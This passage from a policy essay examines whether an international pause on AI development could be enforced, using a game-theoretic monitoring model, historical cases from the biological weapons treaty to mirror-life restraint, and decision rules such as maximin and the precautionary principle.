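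The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither state builds the technology, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Building subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both comply with the ban, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| Before monitoring | Follower complies | Follower builds |
|---|---|---|
| Leader complies | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
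| Leader builds | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With it, the compliant country may discover a breakout during the response window, the time in which it can still answer before the breakout becomes decisive. It then restarts its own programme, and both countries get the race payoff of 1.0. A government thinking of cheating is therefore giving up a certain 2.5 for a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. The gamble isn't worth taking if the chance of discovery is at least

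(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

This partly answers Iklé's worry about restorative responses. Gan's response only restarts the race, but it still deters because the agreement was worth much more than the race. If the agreement had been worth 1.2 instead of 2.5, deterrence would have required a 91% chance of discovery.

For a 32% chance of discovery within *w* months, monitoring must produce an average of at least 0.383/*w* findings per month. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 per month, or one finding every 31 months. Monitoring at a rate of *m* findings per month reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. This limits the rate to 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month. Monitoring can meet both requirements only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

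At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up, even if the leader had stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that started a year into it could catch up in 8.6 months.

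The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. By then the follower is no closer to the leader in visible capability, but it could catch up much faster. The countries could still deter each other with more monitoring, but they would rather race than take on the extra monitoring.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
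| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never supportable |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never supportable |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so the agreement is worth more to both countries. They are then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation still holds at month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a secret project could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

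In Roussel and colleagues' model, cooperation is hardest between equal rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The countries wouldn't pay for that at the baseline price, but at half that price they could at least begin an agreement. If the leader expects to win most of the control in a race, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat.

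Gan says the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. The model probably overstates the danger from the follower by treating a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. But if the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be the first to develop AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, because its research is so much faster. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower could do something important with it.

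Even if both countries comply, the pause might not make them much safer. In Gan's simulations, a 24-month mutual pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7%, compared with 80% in a race, if the first country to finish development can end the danger from the other. If the second country instead finishes too, with its own risks, the chance after the same pause is 79%.

### When the danger is too great or too small

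The risks in the payoff table are much milder than those in Gan's simulations, where a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause has only a 2.3% chance. When Gan uses the simulated risks in the game, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. For the first six months, a race would be so dangerous that a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it from cheating. As safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, the threat to restart becomes believable.

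A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier to keep. If AI development at full speed has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the leading country is willing to restart from the beginning, but both countries gain less from cooperating. The agreement can then be sustained for only about three days at the baseline price of monitoring, and for 5.3 months at half that price.

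Whether fear strengthens a ban therefore depends on what governments fear. In the payoff table, a lone breakout has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance were above 34%, the cheater would expect a payoff of less than 2.5 even if it succeeded, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust game. Yudkowsky and Soares have this case in mind when they say that leaders who understand superintelligence won't want to build it. But suppose the risk from a lone breakout stays at 20% and the risk from a race rises from 40% to more than 53%. The injured country would then rather accept the breakout than join a race, which makes cheating safer for the cheater.

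The draft superintelligence treaty could solve this problem by letting members use sanctions or force to stop a secret project instead of starting their own. The threat of sanctions or force could remain believable however dangerous a race became, as long as carrying it out didn't risk a major war.

### From deterrence to enforceability

Even a ban that deters cheating can fail, because a government that cheats anyway in Gan's baseline succeeds 68% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that one of the two governments cheats regardless, perhaps because its leader misjudges the odds, the ban fails about 14% of the time for this reason alone.

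The governments also have to trust each other. In Gan's model, racing remains a stable outcome even after they set up monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to build will want to build too. If there is a 70% chance that both settle on complying, *e* is about 0.70 × 0.86, or 60%, which is below the roughly 63% that a ban needs in the report's main example.

Monitoring strong enough to catch most cheaters would raise this figure, but the two countries may refuse it. Gan assumes they would accept as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for, and explicitly leaves the security risks of inspection out of his game. Coe and Vaynman think the budget for inspectors is usually trivial and that the real obstacle is what the inspectors might learn. Cheaper inspections would make Gan's agreement last longer, but they would not persuade a government that fears spies. Suppose that government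 refused any monitoring above 0.0445 findings per month, somewhat less than Gan's countries would pay for. Cooperation would then end at month 12 instead of 18.9, however cheap the inspections became.

The models also cover different lengths of time. Roussel and colleagues describe a single choice, and Gan describes a three-year pause. If computing power kept growing, a fifty-year ban on Gan's terms would have an *e* close to zero, because its response window would eventually become too short for any affordable monitoring. Negotiators could require faster detection each year, schedule an earlier end to the pause, or slow the shrinking of the window by limiting growth in computing power. Gan thinks repeated renewals might also help, because a government that expects to benefit from future agreements has more to lose by cheating on the current one. False alarms would weaken this incentive,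 since a country that kept its word could still end up in a race.

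## What past prohibitions show about enforcement

Game theory suggests that rivals will keep a ban only if they can catch a cheater in time and make cheating unprofitable. The 1972 ban on biological weapons provided for neither, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. It may have been worth adopting anyway, because the countries that kept it gave up very little.

### Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill, and destroy its stocks, but would continue research on defences. Wampler (2001) collects the declassified record in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review that April because he expected criticism, fuelled by the Vietnam War, to grow. The biologist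 Matthew Meselson argued in studies he sent to the White House that the weapons were risky and of little use, and a panel of presidential science advisers recommended getting rid of them.

Biological weapons were of little use to the United States mainly because it had nuclear weapons. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, secret field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, and defence planners may have feared that poorer countries would adopt them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". A ban would then protect an American advantage.

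Giving up biological weapons seems to have caused little argument. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarizes the minutes of the National Security Council meeting held a week before the announcement. The discussion focused on chemical weapons, which the United States kept for decades more.

### A treaty without inspections

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969. When a member of parliament asked about inspections that November, the government replied that they would have to be so intrusive that many states would not accept them, and would still provide "no guarantee against clandestine production" (Hansard, *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*, 1969). American officials also knew they might miss a violation, and in their 1969 review they agreed that they needed better intelligence about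 other countries' programmes.

The final text of the Biological Weapons Convention was weaker than the British draft. It came directly from a Soviet redraft of March 1971, according to Hansard (1971). Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that the two superpowers removed provisions for on-site verification and a ban on research. Losing the verification provisions mattered less than it might seem, because Britain had already ruled out inspecting laboratories. Critics in Parliament wanted to restore an automatic United Nations investigation whenever a country complained that someone had used biological weapons. Under the final treaty, a country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

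So the parties went ahead knowing that they probably couldn't detect cheating and had no agreed way to punish it. This was a fairly easy choice for the United States, because it had decided to disarm whether or not anyone else did.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty. Leitenberg describes a network of 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

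Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision largely to two men, a general who ran the existing programme and a chemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. Zilinskas thinks he probably argued that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to create new weapons. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon.

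The evidence for this account is thin. The Soviet documents on the decision are still secret, so Zilinskas relies on interviews and memoirs, and the defector who described Ovchinnikov's memorandum had never read it. But if the account is right, Ovchinnikov and his allies gained from the programme whether or not their country did. The usual models leave out this possibility because they treat each government as a single player.

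The FBI and the US Army may have made things worse by using a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the American biological weapons programme was continuing after 1969. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought this might have caused the great expansion of Soviet anthrax production. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarizes their view more cautiously, saying the deception may have reinforced an existing belief. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that it hadn't affected the decision to violate the treaty. These accounts could all be true if the deception influenced how much anthrax the Soviets made, but not whether they had a programme.

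The CIA also violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stockpile, including 100 grams of anthrax, which Congress exposed in 1975. Wampler thinks revelations like this one probably helped motivate the Soviet programme, but it came too late to explain a Soviet decision made in 1971.

### Seventeen years to find it

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. In October 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and gave Western governments much firmer evidence that it was violating the treaty.

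Detection didn't end the Soviet biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who ran it in their jobs. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visits, then let the negotiations over the details collapse by 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg testified.

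Iklé had warned that a government harmed by a violation might care more about its other dealings with the violator than about punishing it. In 1990 those dealings included German reunification and the end of the Cold War. The West had more success with the civilian part of the network, where American and European funding to convert laboratories to peaceful work also gave it access to them.

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add verification to the treaty, but the United States rejected the resulting protocol in July 2001. Wampler reports that the US government doubted the protocol could detect cheating and worried that it would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. This is close to the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. Dando and Whitby (2025) think an effective treaty would probably need declarations,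 visits and inspections, but that the convention is unlikely to be strengthened quickly.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still has no inspectors in 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reports that a working group made some progress in August on a system for reviewing new science, but members remained deeply divided over export controls. The group had one session left, on 7–11 December, before a review conference in 2027. The biological section of the US State Department's latest available compliance report (2025) covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the report's finding that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme.

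### Whether the biological ban did better than no ban

The ban on biological weapons could not keep every country from developing them. Whether it was a mistake depends on what would have happened without it.

The Soviet leadership approved its expansion before the treaty existed, so it would probably have built up its arsenal anyway. If the United States had continued too, there would have been two large programmes instead of one, and Ovchinnikov would have been right that the Americans would use genetic engineering. American work might also have improved the Soviet programme. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the earlier American programme, and that the Soviets apparently copied designs from careless American publications.

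Most of this benefit came from Nixon's decision, but the treaty made that decision harder to reverse and made biological weapons shameful. Unlike nuclear powers, governments that have them now deny it. Iraq and South Africa still ran secret programmes in the 1980s, but governments that deny having the weapons can't use them to impress anyone.

However, the ban may have left Western countries less prepared, because officials who think a threat has gone have less reason to fund vaccines and detectors. It also left biological weapons with the Soviet government, which was willing to take greater risks. Its arsenal included plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person, whereas none of the American agents did.

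The ban probably did somewhat better than no ban would have. In the basic model, *F* was at least as high as *A*, so the ban did not have to reach a break-even level of enforceability. But this was true only because nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack, and because having germ weapons was much less harmful than using them. If the Soviet Union had been building something that would cause a catastrophe as soon as it worked, it would have had 17 years to finish it.

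### Nuclear and chemical weapons

The Baruch Plan proposed much stronger enforcement than the biological treaty, but it never came into force. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it wanted to keep its veto.

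The American and Soviet plans for banning atomic weapons each left the other side exposed during the transition. Under the American plan, presented by Bernard Baruch, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. The UN commission endorsed the American proposal in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

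The two cases are discouraging. Governments accepted an unenforceable ban on weapons they thought they could do without, but failed to agree on banning the weapon they wanted most, even though that ban would have been enforceable. The bans that states adopt are therefore a biased sample, because they tend to cover technologies that at least some of the main powers are willing to give up.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 avoided part of this problem by letting five countries keep their weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. By one count, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The treaty was only partly responsible, because American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave those countries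 a substitute for their own bombs.

Whether this record counts as a success depends on how many violators the world can tolerate. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own. Israel had probably built its first shortly before. In 2004 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to build them. If four of 40 built weapons, restraint held in 90% of cases. That is a good result for nuclear weapons, but it would be a failure for a technology if a single violator could cause a catastrophe.

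The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain in 2026, but its failed review conferences are weak evidence about enforcement, because its obligations continue without a new document and the earlier failures had narrow causes. This year's conference ended on 22 May without agreement among the 191 parties even on what Lederer (2026), in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, calls a "watered-down" document. It was the third in a row to fail, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and that Russia objected in 2022 to references to a Ukrainian power plant it had occupied.

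Military force can destroy equipment and set a weapons programme back, but it can also deprive the enforcers of their best source of information about what is left. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and President Trump said that the war of 2026 also aimed to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Newsday reported that Iran had not let international inspectors into the bombed sites.

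Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who confirmed in July 2023 that members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. The weapons' low military value made this easier. Zilinskas quotes a Soviet general who said that chemical weapons "had lost their significance" once nuclear weapons existed, but that the Soviet Union still couldn't let the United States have more of them. Even a weapon of secondary value may therefore need a verified agreement before rivals will give it up.

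Inspectors are much less successful against small or undeclared stocks. Syria joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and handed over its declared stockpile, but went on using chlorine and sarin. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury in 2018. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports an American finding that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to meet their commitments. Syria's record could still improve, because the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 invited inspectors back to look for what he hid.

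### Ozone and alcohol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful ban on a widely used technology. Countries have eliminated nearly 99% of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-damaging chemicals it controls. The big chemical companies could make substitutes and expected to sell them. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

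Violations also leave evidence in the air that anyone with the right instruments can measure. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Even in this favourable case, the violation lasted about six years before anyone reported it, though it did little lasting harm.

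Alcohol prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, had almost none of these advantages. Anyone with sugar and yeast could make alcohol, and many people wanted it. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60–70% within several years. A ban that cuts use by a third can still improve public health.

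### Germline editing and mirror life

Bans on human germline editing, which changes genes that children can inherit, rely heavily on scientists' concern for their reputations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and the organizers of an international summit had called it irresponsible in 2015. He seems to have expected praise, but a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

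Before the first babies from edited embryos were born in China in 2018, the country's rules were mostly guidelines without criminal penalties. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime, and by 2020 about 75 countries prohibited it in some form. Nobody had announced another such birth by late 2025, but several American companies were raising money to study the technique. People lose little from these bans for now, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead. If editing became safe and could prevent common diseases or make children healthier, demand would probably grow.

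It is hard to know how well the ban on creating gene-edited children works. People found out about He Jiankui's experiment because he wanted them to. A clinic that wanted to stay secret might avoid notice for years, since an edited child looks like any other.

Mirror life offers a chance to act before anyone can build it. Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and so might the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make them and funders not to pay for the work. Some of the 38 had previously been working towards mirror cells.

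Conditions for restraint on mirror life are about as good as they ever get. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and no company was making money from one. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs, without creating anything alive. In 2025 a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a moratorium, but no treaty deals specifically with mirror life. Voluntary restraint will get harder if related research makes the last steps cheap, because a single laboratory could then make a mirror bacterium even if all the others held back.

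### The cases side by side

The entries for makers and benefits are rough judgments. "Visibility" means how easily outsiders could notice a violation.

| Case | Capable makers | Visibility | Benefit forgone | Substitutes | Means of response | Delay, or use prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Dozens of states | Low | Small for nuclear powers | Nuclear weapons | Complaint to the Security Council | No delay in the Soviet Union |
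| Baruch Plan, 1946 | One, with a few close behind | High for large plants | Very large | None | Punishment without a veto | None, because states never adopted it |
| Nuclear weapons, 1968 | About 40 states | High for fuel plants, low for design work | Large | Protection by allies | Sanctions and force | Nine nuclear states instead of a feared 15 to 25 |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Dozens of states and some small groups | High for stockpiles, low for small batches | Small | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Inspections, sanctions, occasional air strikes | All declared stocks destroyed |
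| Ozone-damaging chemicals, 1987 | Dozens of companies | High, after a delay | Moderate at first | Good | Trade limits and aid | Nearly 99% |
| Alcohol in the US, 1920 | Millions of people | Low | Large for drinkers | Few | Police and prison | About 70% at first, later 30% to 40% |
| Germline editing | Hundreds of laboratories and clinics | Low | Small so far | Embryo screening | Prison, loss of reputation | All but three known births |
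| Mirror life | None yet | Fairly high while it needs large teams | Small | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Withholding of funds | Too early to tell |

Substitutes for the banned technology seem to matter at least as much as inspections. The ozone and chemical weapons bans had both, and did well. The nuclear treaty has done best among countries with a powerful ally, whose protection can substitute for their own weapons. Eight cases are too few to establish this pattern, and the effects of substitutes and inspections are hard to separate because governments are also more willing to accept inspectors when they have little interest in the banned technology.

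### Two surveys with opposite conclusions

The writer Kevin Kelly tried to find every large-scale ban on a technology in the last thousand years. In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, he reports about 40, counting only official bans by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. The targets included crossbows, vaccines, bathtubs and the internet. A few bans lasted for centuries, such as one on ocean-going ships in Ming China, but most ended around the time the technology would have become obsolete anyway. Kelly finds that bans have become shorter as technological change has sped up, and concludes that they can only postpone a technology.

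The shortening of bans in Kelly's chart may be partly due to which bans it includes. It covers only bans that have ended, so a ban that began ten years before he drew it could appear only if it lasted less than ten years. Recent bans that are still holding, which might turn out to be the longest, are left out. His list also consists largely of local bans on things that were thriving elsewhere, so it is weak evidence about a worldwide ban on something nobody has built. Supporters of a ban may also want only a delay, which Kelly himself allows could give people time to find a better replacement.

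Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, looked for technologies that had seemed promising or even inevitable but that people delayed, abandoned or never built, and he found many. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Nobody built the physicist Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Plans for nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet computer network were also abandoned. Maas concludes that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint.

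Few of these cases involved a ban that anyone had to enforce. Atomic aircraft were expensive and dangerous to their own crews, and infighting doomed other projects. Maas acknowledges this problem but replies that such cases can also mislead in the other direction, because when a government abandons a weapon for moral or political reasons, people tend to assume it would never have worked.

Kelly mostly counted bans on things people wanted, while Maas mostly counted things people turned out not to want enough, so both could be right. Neither survey gives a usable estimate of *e*. That would require a list of all bans on dangerous technologies, including those still in force, and a reliable record of who broke them. The surveys even disagree on how long Japan's shoguns banned guns. Kelly says a century, and Maas says 250 years.

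In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments already restrict nuclear energy, new drugs, housing and even hairdressing, often more than they should. This is good evidence that regulation can slow a legal industry. But a government can shut the shop of a hairdresser who ignores the licensing board, and no authority has that kind of power over the United States and China.

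Maas is also cautious about applying his cases to AI. Restraint has been easier when a project was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Many competing companies develop AI, and they can sell each new model. By these standards, mirror life is a much better candidate for restraint than AI.

### Gaps in the record

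Successful restraint leaves little evidence. A government that decides against a weapon may never announce that it considered one, and the papers may stay secret for decades. A list of famous bans will therefore contain too many failures. But some bans appear successful only because nobody has discovered the violations yet. In 1985 a historian could reasonably have listed the biological weapons treaty as a success, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

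Confidence that a rival is obeying a ban should grow only slowly as years pass without a discovered violation. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival has a secret programme, and that any such programme has a 6% chance of being discovered each year, so discovery would take about 17 years on average. After ten years without a discovery, the chance that the programme exists is still 35%. It takes about 36 years without one for that chance to fall to 10%.

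The largest gap in the record of past bans concerns technologies that are both cheap to build and decisive. Alcohol was cheap but didn't threaten the country, while nuclear weapons were decisive but needed enormous factories. Biological weapons came closest to being both, but even the Soviet ones had serious limits. Leitenberg found that the aircraft meant to deliver them couldn't reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and that the stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains after nearly two decades of genetic engineering. If a small group could make a pathogen that spread around the world by itself, it would need neither the aircraft nor the 40 to 50 facilities. There is no past ban on anything like that from which to estimate *e*.

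## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are unknown

Past bans don't give a reliable value for *e*, and often nobody knows how dangerous a new technology is either. Governments still have to decide whether to ban it. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and two governments with the same information could reach opposite decisions if they used different rules.

### One choice under several rules

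Suppose a technology is either dangerous or safe, and a ban on it either holds or fails. The invented numbers in the table measure how good each result would be, with 0 for a catastrophe.

| | Technology is dangerous | Technology is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 0 | 100 |
| Ban that holds | 60 | 60 |
| Ban that fails | 0 | 90 |

A ban that holds is worth the same whether the technology is safe or dangerous, because nobody gets it. If a ban on a safe technology fails, people get most of the benefit after some delay and expense.

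Expected value weights each result by its probability. If *e*, the chance that the ban holds, is 50%, the ban is worth 30 on average when the technology is dangerous and 75 when it is safe. The ban is the better choice once the chance of danger passes about 45%. The threshold is 40% for a ban that is certain to hold and 68% for one with a 10% chance of holding.

People who don't know the probabilities sometimes treat every possibility as equally likely. In the table, this narrowly favours the ban, 52.5 to 50. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) calls the assumption arbitrary, because having no information about two possibilities is no reason to think them equally likely. The result also depends on how people list the possibilities. If they distinguish two ways for the technology to be safe and only one for it to be dangerous, the probability of danger falls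 to a third, and acceptance scores higher than the ban, 67 to 60.

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it needs no probabilities. It would favour a ban that was certain to hold, whose worst outcome scores 60, over acceptance, whose worst outcome scores 0. But a ban that might fail has the same worst outcome as acceptance, so the two options tie. If a failed ban is even slightly worse than acceptance, perhaps because a more careless group builds the technology, maximin favours acceptance even when the ban has a 99% chance of holding.

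Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice in hindsight. Accepting a dangerous technology loses 60 if a ban would have held. Banning a safe one loses 40 if the ban holds and 10 if it fails. The largest possible regret is therefore 60 for acceptance and 40 for the ban, so the rule favours the ban. It would still favour the ban if a failed ban were considerably worse than acceptance. But it would also favour a ban that had only a 1% chance of holding, whereas maximising expected value would require a 94% chance of danger to justify that ban.

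A government that trusts its estimate of *e* can avoid this problem by averaging over success and failure before it calculates regret. If *e* is 50%, the largest regret is 30 for acceptance and 25 for the ban. The ban is better only if *e* is above a third.

People may also know the chance of danger only roughly, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. Suppose that chance is between 10% and 60%, and *e* is 50%. Acceptance then has an expected value between 40 and 90, and the ban has one between 48 and about 70. Someone who compares the lowest expected values will choose the ban (48 versus 40), while someone who compares the midpoints of the two ranges will choose acceptance (65 versus 59).

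### Weak and strong precaution

Governments usually discuss caution in terms of the precautionary principle, which has more than twenty definitions. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) sorts the main ones by strength. The weak form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures for lack of full scientific certainty.

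A stronger form of the precautionary principle came from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment without mentioning what the precautions cost, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. An even stronger version would stop a risky activity until scientists show that the damage will not happen.

The weak form is compatible with expected value, because whether a ban is cost-effective depends partly on whether it will hold. Kaivanto compares the expected loss from wrongly stopping a safe technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing a dangerous one. If the evidence can't help tell the two cases apart, the better policy is the one with the smaller expected loss. With the numbers in the table and an *e* of 50%, this comparison again gives a threshold of about 45%.

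Kaivanto also uses this to explain why people polarize when they stop trusting scientists. Each group relies on its own view of which mistake would be worse, and evidence no longer brings them closer to agreement. When the evidence is more informative, there is a middle range in which waiting and monitoring is best.

The strong forms are much harder to apply to a ban. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein points out that there are risks on all sides, so a government that tried to take every precaution would have to forbid every option, including doing nothing. Supporters of a ban that may fail can't prove that it won't leave the technology to somebody more dangerous. The strictest version of the principle would therefore forbid both the technology and the ban. A defender of the principle could reply that the burden of proof should fall only on people who introduce a new hazard. This is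 reasonable for a ban that withholds a licence, but less so for one that relies on mass surveillance or military strikes, which are new hazards themselves.

### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower form of precaution in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). In one of his examples, as Sunstein describes it, you either get $100 or get shot under one option, and you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist under the other. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it seems sensible to take the second option to avoid being shot.

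Gardiner borrows three conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes. They must care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options they reject must have possible outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that only realistic threats should count, since otherwise any imaginable disaster could block any action. He thinks climate change and genetically modified crops plausibly meet the conditions.

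Sunstein replies that the example of modified crops now looks badly out of date, which should make people careful about applying the argument to new technologies. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have found a core principle. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better, and that these practices can't be ranked from weak to strong.

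Sunstein defends maximin against two common objections. Economists have often said that it makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Giving up great wealth to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would be absurd, but the probability in that example is known, and maximin is meant for cases where it isn't. Other economists argue that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, and those choices don't show that they know the odds.

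Sunstein is less comfortable with the condition about gains. If people lose almost nothing by avoiding a catastrophe, they hardly need a theory to justify doing so, but in real disputes they usually lose a lot. Preventing every worst case from AI, for example, would mean giving up large improvements in health, safety and income. He also imagines a society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent heavily to eliminate each one, it could become poor and have nothing left to spend on ordinary dangers that were almost certain to happen.

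The maximin rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Cass Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls it generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive in some circumstances. His later paper recommends a rough comparison of outcomes that doesn't need probabilities. Maximin makes most sense if one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and people lose little by avoiding it. If the worst cases are similar but one option has a much better best case, people should choose that option. When a ban may fail, that option is often to allow the technology, because the worst case is the same and the best case is better.

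### The missing guarantee

Rawls's condition about gains refers to a minimum that people can "be sure of" by following maximin. A ban provides that minimum if it is certain to hold, but if it may fail, people could give up some of the technology's benefits and still suffer the catastrophe. Gardiner's argument is therefore a good reason to ban a dangerous technology only if governments can rely on the ban.

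Supporters of the ban could treat enforcement as an ordinary risk and use maximin only for the unknown danger. If the technology is dangerous and *e* is 50%, the ban is worth 30 on average, which is better than 0. But the actual outcome would be either 60 or a catastrophe. The average would be a more useful guide if a society could make many such choices and survive its failures.

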